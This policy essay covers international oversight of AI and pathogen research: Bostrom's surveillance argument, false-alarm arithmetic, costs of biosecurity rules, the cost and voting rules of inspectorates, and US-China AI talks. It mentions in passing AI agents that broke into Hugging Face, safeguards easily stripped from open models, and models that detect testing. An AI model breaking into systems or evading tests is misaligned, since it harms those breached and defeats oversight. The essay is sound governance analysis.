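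Neither case is evidence that anyone could force a rival state to comply. The Commerce Department was dealing with an American company, whose offices, staff and bank accounts are within reach of American courts. It has no such power over a Chinese government laboratory, and an international body would have no such power over either country. OpenAI chose to pause, had the final say on restarting, and controls the system that carries out its halt orders. A government that had decided to cheat could refuse a halt order, or obey it at declared sites and continue the work at a secret one.

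The United States and China could learn more from a joint rehearsal in which, on an agreed signal, one large data centre in each country halted training for an hour while inspectors from the other country watched the power meters. This would test whether each government would let the other's signal stop work in its own territory, though only for an hour agreed in advance.

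## Surveillance of research, its benefits, costs and safeguards

Any search for secret laboratories or computing clusters collects information about people who have done nothing wrong. Some governments already check the backgrounds of scientists who handle dangerous microbes, and newer proposals include monitoring what people ask AI models and what DNA they order. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how far such monitoring might have to go.

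### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that a real bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

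His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. For technologies that small groups could use, the argument runs roughly like this:

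1. Someone discovers a fairly easy way to cause mass destruction. It needn't be as easy as the glass-and-battery bomb. A germ that took five semi-skilled people a year to make would qualify if one release could kill billions.
2. A few people would use it, even at the cost of their own lives. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
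3. Punishment doesn't deter such people. Censorship only buys time, because other scientists can rediscover the secret, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere.
4. States would therefore have to catch attackers while they were still preparing, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.
5. A single state that refused could become a base for attacks on all the others, so some form of global governance would have to make every state take part.

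Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He thinks halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours avoiding especially risky research and developing protective technologies first. Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. Suppose devastation might take anything from one attacker to a million, with each tenfold step in between equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers would then cut the risk by only about 5%, because it covers less than a third of one of the six steps. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% or 10%.

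To illustrate intensive monitoring, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software looks for suspicious activity. If the software finds any, an officer watches the feed and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone at about $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion. The $140 is a price that he thinks falling technology costs might make possible, not an estimate of the system's cost in 2019. He suggests that such a system could save money by preventing ordinary crime.

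Bostrom concedes that the system would carry serious dangers. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to persecute people with unpopular beliefs. Even without abuse, people who knew everything was recorded might stop saying anything provocative. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, there might be no rival country left to show that another way was better. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories.

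### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that the danger is large enough to justify such surveillance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". The few who want to commit it rarely have the necessary skill.

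Bostrom argues that one person could cause a catastrophe if the technology were destructive enough, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that AI could supply the skill that would-be attackers lack. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, recalls that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed. The cult had the motive but lacked the ability, so its failure is reassuring only while that ability stays rare.

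Other critics fear the people who would run the system. Bostrom quotes Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined cameras in every home that police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when a worse government took power. Bostrom himself uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for this risk, and he offers several replies:

- States could build the system in advance but leave most of it unused. Waiting until a threat appeared would be too late if the warning came only hours or days ahead.
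- "Structured transparency" could limit abuse. Several independent groups would have to approve each use, and officials would see only the information they needed.
- A careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in a panic.
- Some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting to prevent mass destruction.

The third reply is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom admits in a note that even a well-run system might inspire copies without the same democratic safeguards. Heavy surveillance could also radicalise people and so create more would-be attackers. As for the fourth, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of either a black ball or a lasting tyranny, and both might be irreversible.

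The system also seems unlikely to stop the largest programmes. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden partly because the secret police watched its staff, and freedom tags would have made that job easier. Bostrom accepts that domestic surveillance may do little about dangers from governments, and might even make them worse. He relies on global governance for those dangers. His main example is a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, and he notes that a race to build superintelligent AI could also push governments or companies to take risks they would rather avoid.

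### Ten malicious researchers in a million

Even honest and skilful monitors can end up flagging mostly innocent people when malicious researchers are rare. Suppose there are a million researchers, 10 of whom plan to do harm, and a test catches 99% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will probably find all 10, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is malicious. If an investigator spent a week on each case, the false alarms would take about 200 years of work. If the test were repeated every year and its errors were random, an innocent scientist would have a 26% chance of at least one false accusation over a 30-year career.

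Bostrom speculates that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The test in this example would flag a thousand innocent people for each plotter. The ratio would be worse if the test were applied to the whole world. If one person in a million were malicious, it would flag about 8,000 malicious people and 80 million innocent ones. To reach Bostrom's ratio, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

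No known test of people's intentions is nearly that accurate, and there have been too few biological terrorists to measure how well a test would catch them. A second, equally accurate test, given only to the people flagged by the first, would leave only about 100 innocent people still flagged alongside the 10 malicious ones if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. But someone who develops anthrax vaccines might fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

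Starting with a smaller group also reduces the number of false alarms. About 8,900 people had clearance to work with the most tightly regulated microbes in the United States at the end of 2024. If one of them were malicious, the first test would produce about 89 false alarms, few enough to investigate properly. But it would miss everyone outside the group. In either case, a flag justifies an inexpensive, discreet second look and is far from sufficient for an arrest.

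### What security rules cost researchers

The United States tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, causing 22 cases of anthrax, five of them fatal. A law passed that year barred certain people, such as fugitives and convicted felons, from possessing listed microbes. A 2002 law led to the registration, security and vetting rules that the Federal Select Agent Program enforces.

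To find out whether these laws had harmed research, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. They excluded papers that the rules could not have affected, such as reviews. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. They also used two databases of research funding to work out how many papers each million dollars had produced:

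| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella* research became about 1.5 times as expensive for reasons other than the new laws. If those reasons raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola research by the same factor, a further increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola remains unexplained.

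Even those figures probably overstate what the rules cost. Morse, an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal studies in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse helped design the original rules in the 1990s, so is not a neutral judge, but these are real gaps in the study. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and new laboratories take years to produce papers.

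The field did well by other measures. Dias and colleagues found that more scientists and institutions were publishing on both Ebola and anthrax after 2002, though newcomers tended to leave sooner than those in *Klebsiella* research. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. They wrote fewer such papers on anthrax, but the decline was limited to work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is odd because the rules mostly exempt that work. Scientists may have avoided the whole subject, or something else may have caused the decline.

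Scientists the team interviewed complained mainly about paperwork and delay. Some said their work took twice as long and that research money was going on guards, walls and cameras, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, waited about a month in 1998 for access to its BSL-4 rooms. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even a lower-level containment laboratory, partly because the Army had added its own rules. Hensley's team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier.

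Later studies have added more examples than numbers. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public health laboratories. Interviewees reported that some institutions had stopped research on the listed microbes, and that many had limited the number of staff who worked on them and scaled back programmes for visiting scientists. The researchers spoke to too few people to say how common this was, and found almost no data on its wider effects. Registration figures are consistent with a decline. The programme covered over 400 facilities and more than 13,000 people at the end of 2012, and 230 organisations and about 8,900 people at the end of 2024. Changes to the list and to research funding may explain part of that. France has some of the world's strictest pathogen rules, and *Bacillus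 anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* suggests that it is time to evaluate their long-term effects on research there too.

The benefits are also hard to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported no thefts of listed microbes and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but this doesn't show that the rules prevented any thefts. Most scientists seem to accept regulation in principle. Morse cites a survey in which 93% of investigators said the government should regulate these microbes. They considered the background check the most effective part of the rules.

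The 2001 anthrax letters show the limits of criminal record checks. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's main biodefence laboratory for about 30 years. He died in 2008, before any trial, and would probably have passed such a check. The government has since required continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous microbes, which gives it a better chance of noticing a change in someone it already trusts.

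### Watching people or watching supplies

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, used false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory and open an account with a supplier of microbes. He ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone, then called again to complain about the delay. What he said about his planned experiments made the staff suspicious, and they told the authorities. His unusual order and phone call were enough to alert them, without a file on his beliefs or friends. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law stopped him from owning them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

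Monitoring supplies usually reveals less about people than monitoring the people themselves:

| What a body watches | What it learns about individuals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Potentially their health, contacts and foreign ties | Anyone outside the monitored group, and trusted insiders |
| DNA orders | Who is buying which sequence | DNA that a laboratory makes itself, and microbes from nature |
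| AI chips | Mainly which company owns them and where they are | What the chips compute, unless it adds other checks |
| Large facilities | Almost nothing | Small sites |

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene. But Morse notes that a trained microbiologist can isolate many of the listed microbes from natural sources without ordering anything.

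For AI, monitoring chips is less intrusive than monitoring people, but it will become less effective if training keeps needing fewer chips. The draft superintelligence treaty would therefore also restrict research and let officials interview researchers, which is much closer to monitoring people.

RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks that could cause a pandemic at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of materials and customers. Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing the source of an attack and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two are real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

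Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the case for sharing records between companies. An attacker might question several AI models, split a DNA order among suppliers and buy equipment from other companies. Each company would see ambiguous activity, while someone with all the records might see a pattern. No company or country could run a system for sharing these records alone, and RAND found that several of the measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts by itself. This is a good argument for some kind of international body.

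Pooling suppliers' signals also reduces false alarms. Suppose a million innocent customers use AI models, order DNA and buy laboratory equipment, and each kind of supplier flags 1% of them as suspicious. Each kind alone would produce 10,000 false alarms. If the three signals were unrelated, all three would flag only about one innocent customer. But the signals are related, because a vaccine team may ask a model about a virus, order its genes and buy equipment to grow it. If a second kind of supplier also flagged a fifth of the customers flagged by the first, and the third flagged a fifth of those, about 400 innocent customers would remain. That is far fewer than 10,000, but investigating only customers flagged by all three would miss an attacker flagged by two.

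However, the pooled records would show what every drug company was working on, making them valuable to thieves and governments. The records would also omit anyone who ran an open model privately. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led the work, says her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open models. She also says a model's safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme.

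Governments could also control the data used to train biological AI models. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers proposed in *Science* that governments limit access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data, much as they already limit access to health records. Legitimate scientists could still apply to use it. One of the researchers, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, says in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) that there is no expert-backed framework for identifying which datasets are dangerous. The group also warned against shutting out scientists from poorer countries. Guerra favours a similar system of tiers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that restricting public data could slow science.

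### How safeguards can fail

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which barred some people from possessing dangerous microbes, also expanded government surveillance. It came with several of the safeguards that people now propose for monitoring research, and those safeguards have a mixed record.

A narrow mandate limits what a body may collect and why. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI seek business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed this. A mandate to monitor "biological risk" could be stretched in the same way. A mandate that listed the exact records a body could collect would be harder to stretch but would also miss new dangers. International inspectors also face pressure from member states. In 1999 newspapers reported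 that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government for its own purposes.

Independent courts can refuse excessive surveillance requests if they hear both sides. A secret American court repeatedly approved the phone records programme after hearing only from the government. In its first 34 years, that court rejected 11 of about 34,000 surveillance applications, although officials often changed or withdrew weak ones before it ruled. In 2015 Congress provided for outside advocates to argue the other side in important cases. People who are wrongly flagged also need a way to appeal. This is difficult to arrange because telling people they have been flagged would warn any real plotters among them. An international body would also face the problem that no court can compel both the American and Chinese governments to obey it.

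Privacy-preserving checks use cryptography to limit what those doing the monitoring can see. For example, a DNA supplier could compare an encrypted order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences and learn only whether they match. The weakness of such a system is that it will search for anything added to the list. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images. Critics objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A list of dangerous DNA sequences would be especially hard for the public to check, because publishing it could help attackers. The body could require several separate organisations to approve each change, but this would achieve little if they all answered to the same government or approved everything out of habit.

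Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a surveillance power after a few years. Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in March 2020. Politicians are reluctant to end a security measure because voters may blame them for the next attack. A better rule would end the power automatically unless the monitoring body published how many real threats and false alarms it had found. The rule would also require the body to delete old records.

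An expiry date on an international body's mandate can let one government end monitoring that most others want to keep, as Russia did when it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea. States could avoid this by letting a majority renew the mandate, but a government that feared abuse could then no longer end the monitoring on its own.

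## Funding, staffing, voting and bringing states in

A government that can't vote to end an inspection programme may still be able to starve it of money. The three organisations closest to the proposed ones differ enormously in what they can spend and in how many members must agree before they act. These figures are rounded and describe the mid-2020s:

| | IAEA | OPCW | BWC support unit |
|---|---|---|---|
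| Members | About 180 | 193 | 189 |
| Yearly budget | Over €400 million, including about €160 million for safeguards | A little over €80 million | About $2 million for the whole convention |
| Staff | About 2,500, including some 275 inspectors | About 500, including some 100 inspectors | About four, none of them inspectors |
| Who decides | A 35-nation board, usually by simple majority; budgets need two thirds | A 41-nation council, by two thirds on matters of substance | All members, by consensus |

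The Biological Weapons Convention costs about as much in a year as the IAEA spends in two days. Even that sum has been hard to collect, and in 2018 the convention's members had to shorten their annual meeting because of unpaid dues.

Rich and populous countries pay most of the UN's budget. Its scale for 2025 to 2027, which the OPCW follows closely, assigns 22% to the United States and 20% to China. An AI inspectorate with the same scale would get about 42% of its money from the two countries it most needed to inspect. Either could cripple it by paying late, or leave altogether, as the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

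### The cost of 4,000 inspectors

Suppose an AI treaty put inspectors at 200 data centres, about twice as many sites as Epoch AI was tracking in mid-2026. Each site has four posts, perhaps at the gate, at the instruments, in the auditing room, and on call for anything odd. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed round the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for leave, sickness and training:

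200 sites × 4 posts × 5 people = 4,000 inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At $130,000 each, 4,000 inspectors would cost $520 million a year, and at $500,000 they would cost $2 billion. Some posts, such as guarding a gate, don't need a senior engineer. If one post in four went to an engineer at $500,000 and the rest paid $130,000, the total would be $890 million.

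Salaries are only part of the cost. The IAEA's safeguards budget comes to nearly €600,000 per inspector because it also pays for analysts, laboratories, cameras and travel. At that rate, 4,000 inspectors would cost more than €2 billion, even if they were paid UN salaries. The cost would probably be lower for inspectors who lived beside a data centre, because they would travel less.

These sums are small by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI counted about 20 million AI chips, so $2 billion a year is about $100 per chip annually, and an H100 costs about $30,000. Finding enough staff would be much harder. The treaty would need forty times as many inspectors as the OPCW has, and more people than the IAEA's entire staff.

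The total also depends heavily on how many sites the treaty covers. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 335 to 1,325 known data centres of about 10 megawatts would mean 6,700 to 26,500 inspectors. Reliable instruments could replace most of them. If a team of four visited a different site each week for 40 weeks a year, 60 teams could visit all 200 sites every month. Those 240 inspectors would cost $120 million even at $500,000 each. But monthly visits would be enough only if the instruments worked between visits and somebody could respond quickly to an alarm. This is a strong financial argument for funding research on network taps and power meters before hiring thousands of inspectors.

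A biological inspectorate would be cheaper. It might make 3,000 laboratory visits a year, roughly the American programme's rate applied worldwide. If each visit took a team of four two weeks, including travel and writing up, and each team made 20 visits a year, the body would need 600 inspectors. At $130,000 each, they would cost $78 million, which is about the OPCW's entire budget and 39 times what the members of the Biological Weapons Convention now spend on it.

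### Tenure limits and ties to industry

The OPCW lets most of its staff stay for no more than seven years. The limit spreads jobs among nationalities and makes it harder for inspectors to grow too friendly with the people they inspect. It also forces experienced inspectors out, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI body should treat this brain drain as a warning. If such a body had 4,000 inspectors and the same limit, at least 570 would leave every year.

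Experience matters a great deal in some jobs. An inspector who has spent ten years comparing inventories will notice things a newcomer won't. Knowledge of how companies train AI models goes out of date much faster, so an engineer who left a laboratory seven years ago may not be much use. A body could therefore offer long careers to its accountants and analysts, and hire engineers for two or three years at a time.

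Short contracts also create a conflict of interest, because an engineer who expects to return to industry has a reason not to annoy it. The usual precautions are to make inspectors sell their shares, keep them away from former employers, and require a gap before they take a job with a company they have inspected. But only a handful of developers train the largest AI models. If a former OpenAI engineer may not inspect OpenAI or its competitors, there are almost no companies left for that engineer to inspect. Inspectors would also have to be paid during the gap, or few engineers would accept the job. Paying 570 departing inspectors $500,000 each for a year would add $285 million.

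American companies are about to try a cheaper arrangement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the Trump administration, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of December. Companies that hire their own auditors can replace them, but an international body could fix this without a large staff by approving the auditors, assigning them to companies, and paying them from a levy collected by governments. It would still need some inspectors of its own to check the auditors' work.

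Governments also interfere with staffing. A state under IAEA safeguards can refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. A new treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may refuse, or give the body the right to send a replacement with the same skills.

### Consensus or a majority

Under consensus, every member has a veto. If each of 189 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass only 15% of the time. With 35 members, it would pass 70% of the time. Governments don't object at random, but consensus becomes much harder to reach as a body grows.

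Requiring consensus can stall even a body that has no power over anyone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews climate science for governments, and its members argued for months before agreeing on a 2027 budget on 4 December 2026. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that members still can't agree when to publish the panel's next main reports. Many rich countries and small island states want them by 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that timetable.

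Members of the nuclear and chemical bodies can outvote objectors. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 by 87 to 15. Under a consensus rule, the objectors could have blocked both decisions. But a country that loses a vote can stop cooperating, and no majority could make the United States or China stay in an AI treaty. Consensus at least prevents members from later disowning what they agreed.

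A treaty can use different voting rules for different decisions. It could require American and Chinese consent to change what it bans, which both countries would insist on anyway, but make inspections difficult to block. The Chemical Weapons Convention already makes challenge inspections difficult to block, at least on paper. Approving budgets for several years at a time would give members fewer chances to demand favours in return for funding.

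### What states get for joining

Most countries will never build a frontier AI model or a BSL-4 laboratory, so they need a reason to pay dues and admit inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards in return for recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five countries with recognised arsenals to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA also helps around 150 countries use the technology for purposes such as cancer radiotherapy and breeding better crops.

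This is a good deal for a country that doesn't want a bomb, but much less appealing to one that does. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, then built its own weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers still have theirs more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, which many other members regard as a broken promise.

An AI treaty could offer members computing time, chips or access to the best models. The draft superintelligence treaty would make membership the only legitimate way to own many AI chips. Either incentive would appeal most to countries that have few chips, where inspectors would have little to inspect. It would appeal less to China. After meeting Xi Jinping's delegation in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of the H200 chips that it may legally buy because it is trying to develop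 its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, two days before the summit began. Restraint is probably the most valuable thing the United States and China could offer each other, but neither could rely on the other's restraint without a way to check it.

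Biology has the same mismatch. A country with no high-containment laboratory might accept inspections in exchange for equipment and training, but the United States, Russia and China already have both, so the offer would give them little reason to accept.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Members of the WHO have been trying to agree on a similar exchange, and the talks have gone badly. The Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025 doesn't provide for laboratory inspections, so it should have been easier to conclude than a treaty that does. Under the exchange, countries that found a dangerous new pathogen would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation.

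The members left the details for an annex, and the agreement can't open for signature until they adopt it. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After two more weeks of talks in November, they promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they made progress in November on both halves of the exchange, and that three more rounds will follow, in January, February and March. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, has joined the leadership of the negotiations.

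Some of the disputes in the WHO's PABS negotiations would also come up in negotiations over an inspectorate. In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens have "pandemic potential", what a country must do when it detects one, which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, and whom an advisory group should report to (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

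The exchange is hard to trust because a country publishes a virus's sequence, which it can't take back, months before the vaccines arrive. By then, the governments of the countries that make the vaccines will want them for their own people. Nuclear help, by contrast, arrives every year, so a country can see whether it is getting what it was promised. An AI treaty could do the same by supplying computing time for as long as a country admitted inspectors. But private companies own most of the chips, just as they own the vaccine factories, so governments would have to buy the computing time or compel the companies to provide it.

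An older agreement suggests that a narrower bargain is possible. Indonesia stopped sharing most of its H5N1 samples in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011, WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic flu. Manufacturers sign contracts promising part of their pandemic vaccines or other help, and contribute money every year to prepare for an outbreak. Reaching agreement required limiting the framework to one disease and a small group of companies, and there has been no flu pandemic since then to show whether the companies will keep their promises.

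### Where the United States and China stand

The United States opposes giving a UN body authority over AI. On 24 September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence for governments each year, but it can't inspect a company or tell a government what to do. A UN body that could do either would presumably meet much stronger American opposition. In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was against strict regulation of AI in any form, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

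Washington is more willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the United States used the same talks to propose a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for incidents and hold another round of dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

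Such a channel could be useful if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, since China might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to cover these details, including how soon a government must report, what it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

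It is unclear whether those talks took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November, but neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

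China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It also wants to host its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. But support for international bodies doesn't mean support for limits on training. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that another Chinese expert, Gong Ke, suggested following civil aviation's example, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

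Incident reporting is therefore the clearest overlap between the two countries. American specialists at a Brookings Institution event in October also favoured starting small. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that each side begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants technical exchanges on problems such as how to test models that recognise when they are being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not the right framework at this stage, partly because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

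### Two powers, a coalition or everyone

Treaties with more members tend to have weaker inspection rights. Two rivals can trade access site for site, but in a large negotiation the governments least willing to admit inspectors can limit what everyone else agrees to. Larger treaties usually offer more consultation instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception, with 193 members and inspection rights that are strong, at least on paper.

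For both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two strongest powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, first settled what they could accept, and most other countries joined later. In 1989, more than three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, the two agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and visit each other's sites. They had also led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, submitting identical texts in 1967. France and China did not join that treaty until 1992.

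Starting with just the United States and China suits AI better than biology, because so much of the world's computing power is in those two countries. They could test inspections at a few data centres without waiting for 190 other governments. But they might write rules to suit themselves and expect everyone else to obey. Across past arms control agreements, duties to report have tended to grow along with rights to inspect, while rights to contest a finding have lagged. Other countries could reasonably ask for a right of appeal and for inspectors of their own nationality before they joined.

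If the two powers can't agree, a coalition could start without one of them, as in Trager's plan for a standards body. The closest nuclear precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven exporting countries began meeting in 1975, after India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied. They agreed on conditions for selling nuclear equipment, and the group now has 48 members. A country that wanted their reactors had to accept safeguards, whether or not it had helped write the rules. But in 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition after heavy American lobbying. A coalition of chipmaking countries would probably face the same pressure to excuse a powerful customer or ally.

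A pathogen body that began with only the United States and China would leave out well over a hundred other countries with high-containment laboratories, and an accident in any of them could start an epidemic. A coalition would be a more practical start. Countries that fund a lot of research and make most synthetic DNA could require screening of DNA orders and outside safety audits, and help poorer members pay for them. Rules that every country had agreed to would have more legitimacy, but the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been waiting for an inspectorate since 2001.
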